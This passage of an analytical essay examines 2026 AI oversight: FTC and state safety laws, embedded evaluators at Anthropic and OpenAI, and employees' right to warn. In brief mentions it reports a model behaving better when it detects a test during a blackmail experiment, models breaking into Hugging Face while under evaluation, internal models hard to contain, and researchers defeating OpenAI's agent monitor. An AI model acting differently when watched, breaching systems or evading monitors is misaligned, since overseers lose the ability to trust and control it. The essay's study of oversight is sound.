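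The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, also began an inquiry into AI companies in the summer. The agency reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It said people at other AI companies had received such demands too, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

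The FTC could act without an AI law because Congress gave it power over unfair or deceptive business practices in 1938. A company that advertises safeguards it does not apply may be deceiving its customers. The inquiry shows that the federal government had more power over these companies than it used in the accord. But a deception case, like a case under SB 53, would depend largely on what the company had promised.

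### Washington and the states

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Some politicians in Washington would prefer the states to have no such laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that California passed its act after the moratorium failed.

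In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that aimed to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The Senate's stalled draft of September 2026 was another attempt to override state laws.

Senator Cruz's complaint about a "patchwork" is weak against these three laws because they are so alike. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Complying with all three costs little more than complying with one. Latham & Watkins tells companies that already meet California's and New York's requirements to expect no significant new spending in Illinois for more than a year. OpenAI's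 support may also mean it does not find the laws very demanding.

The states have meanwhile taken the same power from their own cities. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. A city council in either state could not regulate AI the way Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA in 1977.

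### How late the laws came

Britain and Germany legislated twelve years after the first IVF birth. California passed SB 53 about two years after Anthropic published its first safety policy, and before any AI model had caused the kind of catastrophe the act describes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act even earlier, in April 2021, although legislators had to add the rules on general-purpose models later. If Beck's claim that politics arrives late means that legislators always wait for the harm, it is wrong about these laws.

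Companies largely set the terms of the state and European laws, because they had already decided what a safety policy should contain. Europe kept more power for itself than the states did, but it also built its code around frameworks that companies write.

Parliamentary control has so far shown little sign of causing the obstruction Beck feared. The greater difficulty is that companies can change their rules faster than anyone can check them. If Anthropic keeps revising its policy as often as it did in early 2026, the first Illinois auditors will have to work out which of several versions applied on which date.

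## Outside evaluators and dissenting staff inside AI companies

A safety law works only if someone notices that a model is dangerous. Beck wanted to protect insiders, who can recognise dangers that judges and journalists would miss. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside researchers work in their offices. Axios reported that many employees of the two companies thought their strongest models could not be safely released.

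### The right to criticise

Beck complains of rules that make people "the opinion slaves of those they work for" (p. 234). Under such rules, an engineer may see a risk every day and have to forget it on leaving work. Beck wants a legally protected right to criticise.

He compares this right to the right to strike. Workers do not need their employer's permission to strike, and where the law protects strikes, the employer cannot lawfully dismiss them for it. An engineer with a similar right to criticise could report a danger even if the company wanted to keep it quiet. A company that invites criticism does not grant this right, because it can withdraw the invitation.

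The comparison with strikes is weaker in two other respects. A strike hurts an employer by stopping production, whereas a warning does not harm the company until somebody acts on it. Strikers also act together, while an engineer who speaks up is often alone and easier to punish. Beck discusses neither difference. They may matter less in AI companies, where a few senior researchers who refused to work on a model would be hard to replace.

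Beck also called for rival assessments, but he did not explain who would pay the experts or how they would get information that a company keeps secret.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside organization whose staff work inside an AI company, with privileged access, to assess its models or practices. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

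A model can do harm inside a company long before the public can use it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. A model that detects a test may also behave better than it otherwise would, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator. But its main point is hard to dispute, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation at OpenAI.

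In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar pledge.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was working inside the company with access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the team with equipment and workspace and lets it use internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access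 and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some information from the public. Criminals could misuse part of it, and other parts, such as details of computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show evaluators the evidence and have them publish their reasoned conclusions.

The company also says that evaluators should not own shares in the firm they assess or depend on it financially. METR can probably meet the second condition, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

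Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to reconcile with that principle. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, which gives it a reason to want new models on the market. Anthropic is right that no settled system exists for funding evaluators, but being open about the problem does not remove the conflict of interest.

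METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

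METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, whereas readers of the 2000 glyphosate review did not know that Monsanto had apparently helped to write it.

Readers who cannot see the redacted material still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. This matters more because, according to METR, much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have read the same evidence differently, and nobody outside the two organisations can check.

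For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader power than the October announcement suggests. METR may have done some of the work under earlier terms, because the report came out only three weeks after the announcement.

Redactions had mattered much less in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of misalignment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains the difference. A competitor gains little from learning that another company's model misbehaves, but a lot from learning how that company does research faster. Unfortunately, the speed at which AI improves AI is also one of the facts the public most needs to know.

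The November report had gaps, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), it raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and some people called for regulation.

### Four groups at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

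| Organisation | What it examines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
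| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the terms of its pilot in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent and could screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

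Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the complete report.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but cannot request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because the most damaging evidence will often also be confidential.

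The company may also delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because attackers could exploit them before they are fixed. That reason is much weaker for a finding that managers ignored a warning, which attackers could not exploit.

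Critics objected most strongly to the limits on talking to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limits the conclusions.

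Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Von Arx said only two of the four outside groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the staff's messaging service. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for this work exist yet. It said it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

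Beck wanted engineers to be able to report risks that their employer would prefer to hide. The rule on conversations undermines this remedy more than any redaction does, because an OpenAI engineer outside the approved group cannot discuss a worry in detail with Apollo without OpenAI knowing about the conversation. The engineers with the most reason to be afraid are the least likely to accept that condition. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks of trade secrets, but it could protect them through its existing control over what Apollo publishes.

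Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he also considers it a retreat from Altman's September promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which asked only for an outside auditor or evaluator.

A dispute over the scope of the pilot began within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The agreed plan had covered training, testing and use inside the company. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), researchers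 at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right about the agreement, but the quarrel shows that Apollo was willing to embarrass its host, OpenAI, while its staff still needed the company's cooperation. That is better evidence of independence than a policy document. The quarrel also shows that Apollo could do little beyond complaining.

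### Guests or examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Both work inside the companies they examine, but their powers differ. A bank supervisor works for the state, and the bank cannot remove them. No American law yet requires Anthropic or OpenAI to host an evaluator, and even Illinois's compulsory audits will not begin until 2028.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks METR would probably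 fail a similar test.

He is right about authority, and the October agreement did not change that. The independence from personal ties that he asks for may not be available yet, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them have studied or worked together. Beck's picture of doctors opposing doctors assumes that critics share a training with the people they criticise, but Beck also imagined critics with separate careers, like the fish biologist in his pesticide example. An AI evaluator, by contrast, may want a job next year at the company they are evaluating. OpenAI's rules include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which is a start.

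Goodfire shows how close outside evaluators and AI companies can become. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but a service intended mainly for the developer provides little outside scrutiny.

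The companies also have real security reasons for restricting access. Every evaluator with a login is another person a spy or criminal could target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A company can reasonably conclude from these incidents that evaluators should use its computers on its premises, but not that they should be unable to speak privately to an engineer.

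Outsiders have already used temporary access well. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents after three weeks of trying to defeat it. Companies have reason to welcome this kind of criticism because it helps them repair a product.

AI companies are less certain to consent to an evaluation when the finding would give someone a reason to stop them. A company that expelled an evaluator after a bad report would attract suspicion, so METR and Apollo have more influence than their contracts suggest. But OpenAI's pilots end after weeks or months, so the company could offer narrower terms next time without having to expel anyone.

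Beck's demand for rival assessments has therefore made real progress, at least at these two companies. Outside specialists can now examine evidence that only insiders saw a year earlier, and they can tell the public what they were not allowed to see. But they do this with the companies' permission, whereas Beck asked for a right to do it. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight.

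### Staff who speak for themselves

Employees already have the information that outside evaluators must negotiate to get, but for years some of them could not safely talk about it. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some made up most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign. After the report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

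In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed.

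This was close to what Beck had proposed 38 years earlier, but the signatories addressed their demands to companies rather than legislators. Every current OpenAI employee who signed did so anonymously, which was itself a reason to seek something stronger than commitments from companies.

California has since protected some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to officials, but not those who go to the press. In October, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the risks of self-policing. Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking out, because they rarely know the whole story.

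On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, which reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

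"Many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the research staff, and those who talk to journalists may be more worried than their colleagues. But these employees work for companies whose value depends on selling new models, and many presumably own shares. Warnings that run against their financial interest deserve more weight than the same warnings from a competitor.

The companies did not dismiss the concern. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Six days later, Anthropic announced its delay in pretraining, but there is no evidence that staff pressure prompted the delay.

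Journalists could report the employees' fears but could not test the models. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only OpenAI model, but its agreement forbids it from publishing results about such models. Those findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's committee instead.
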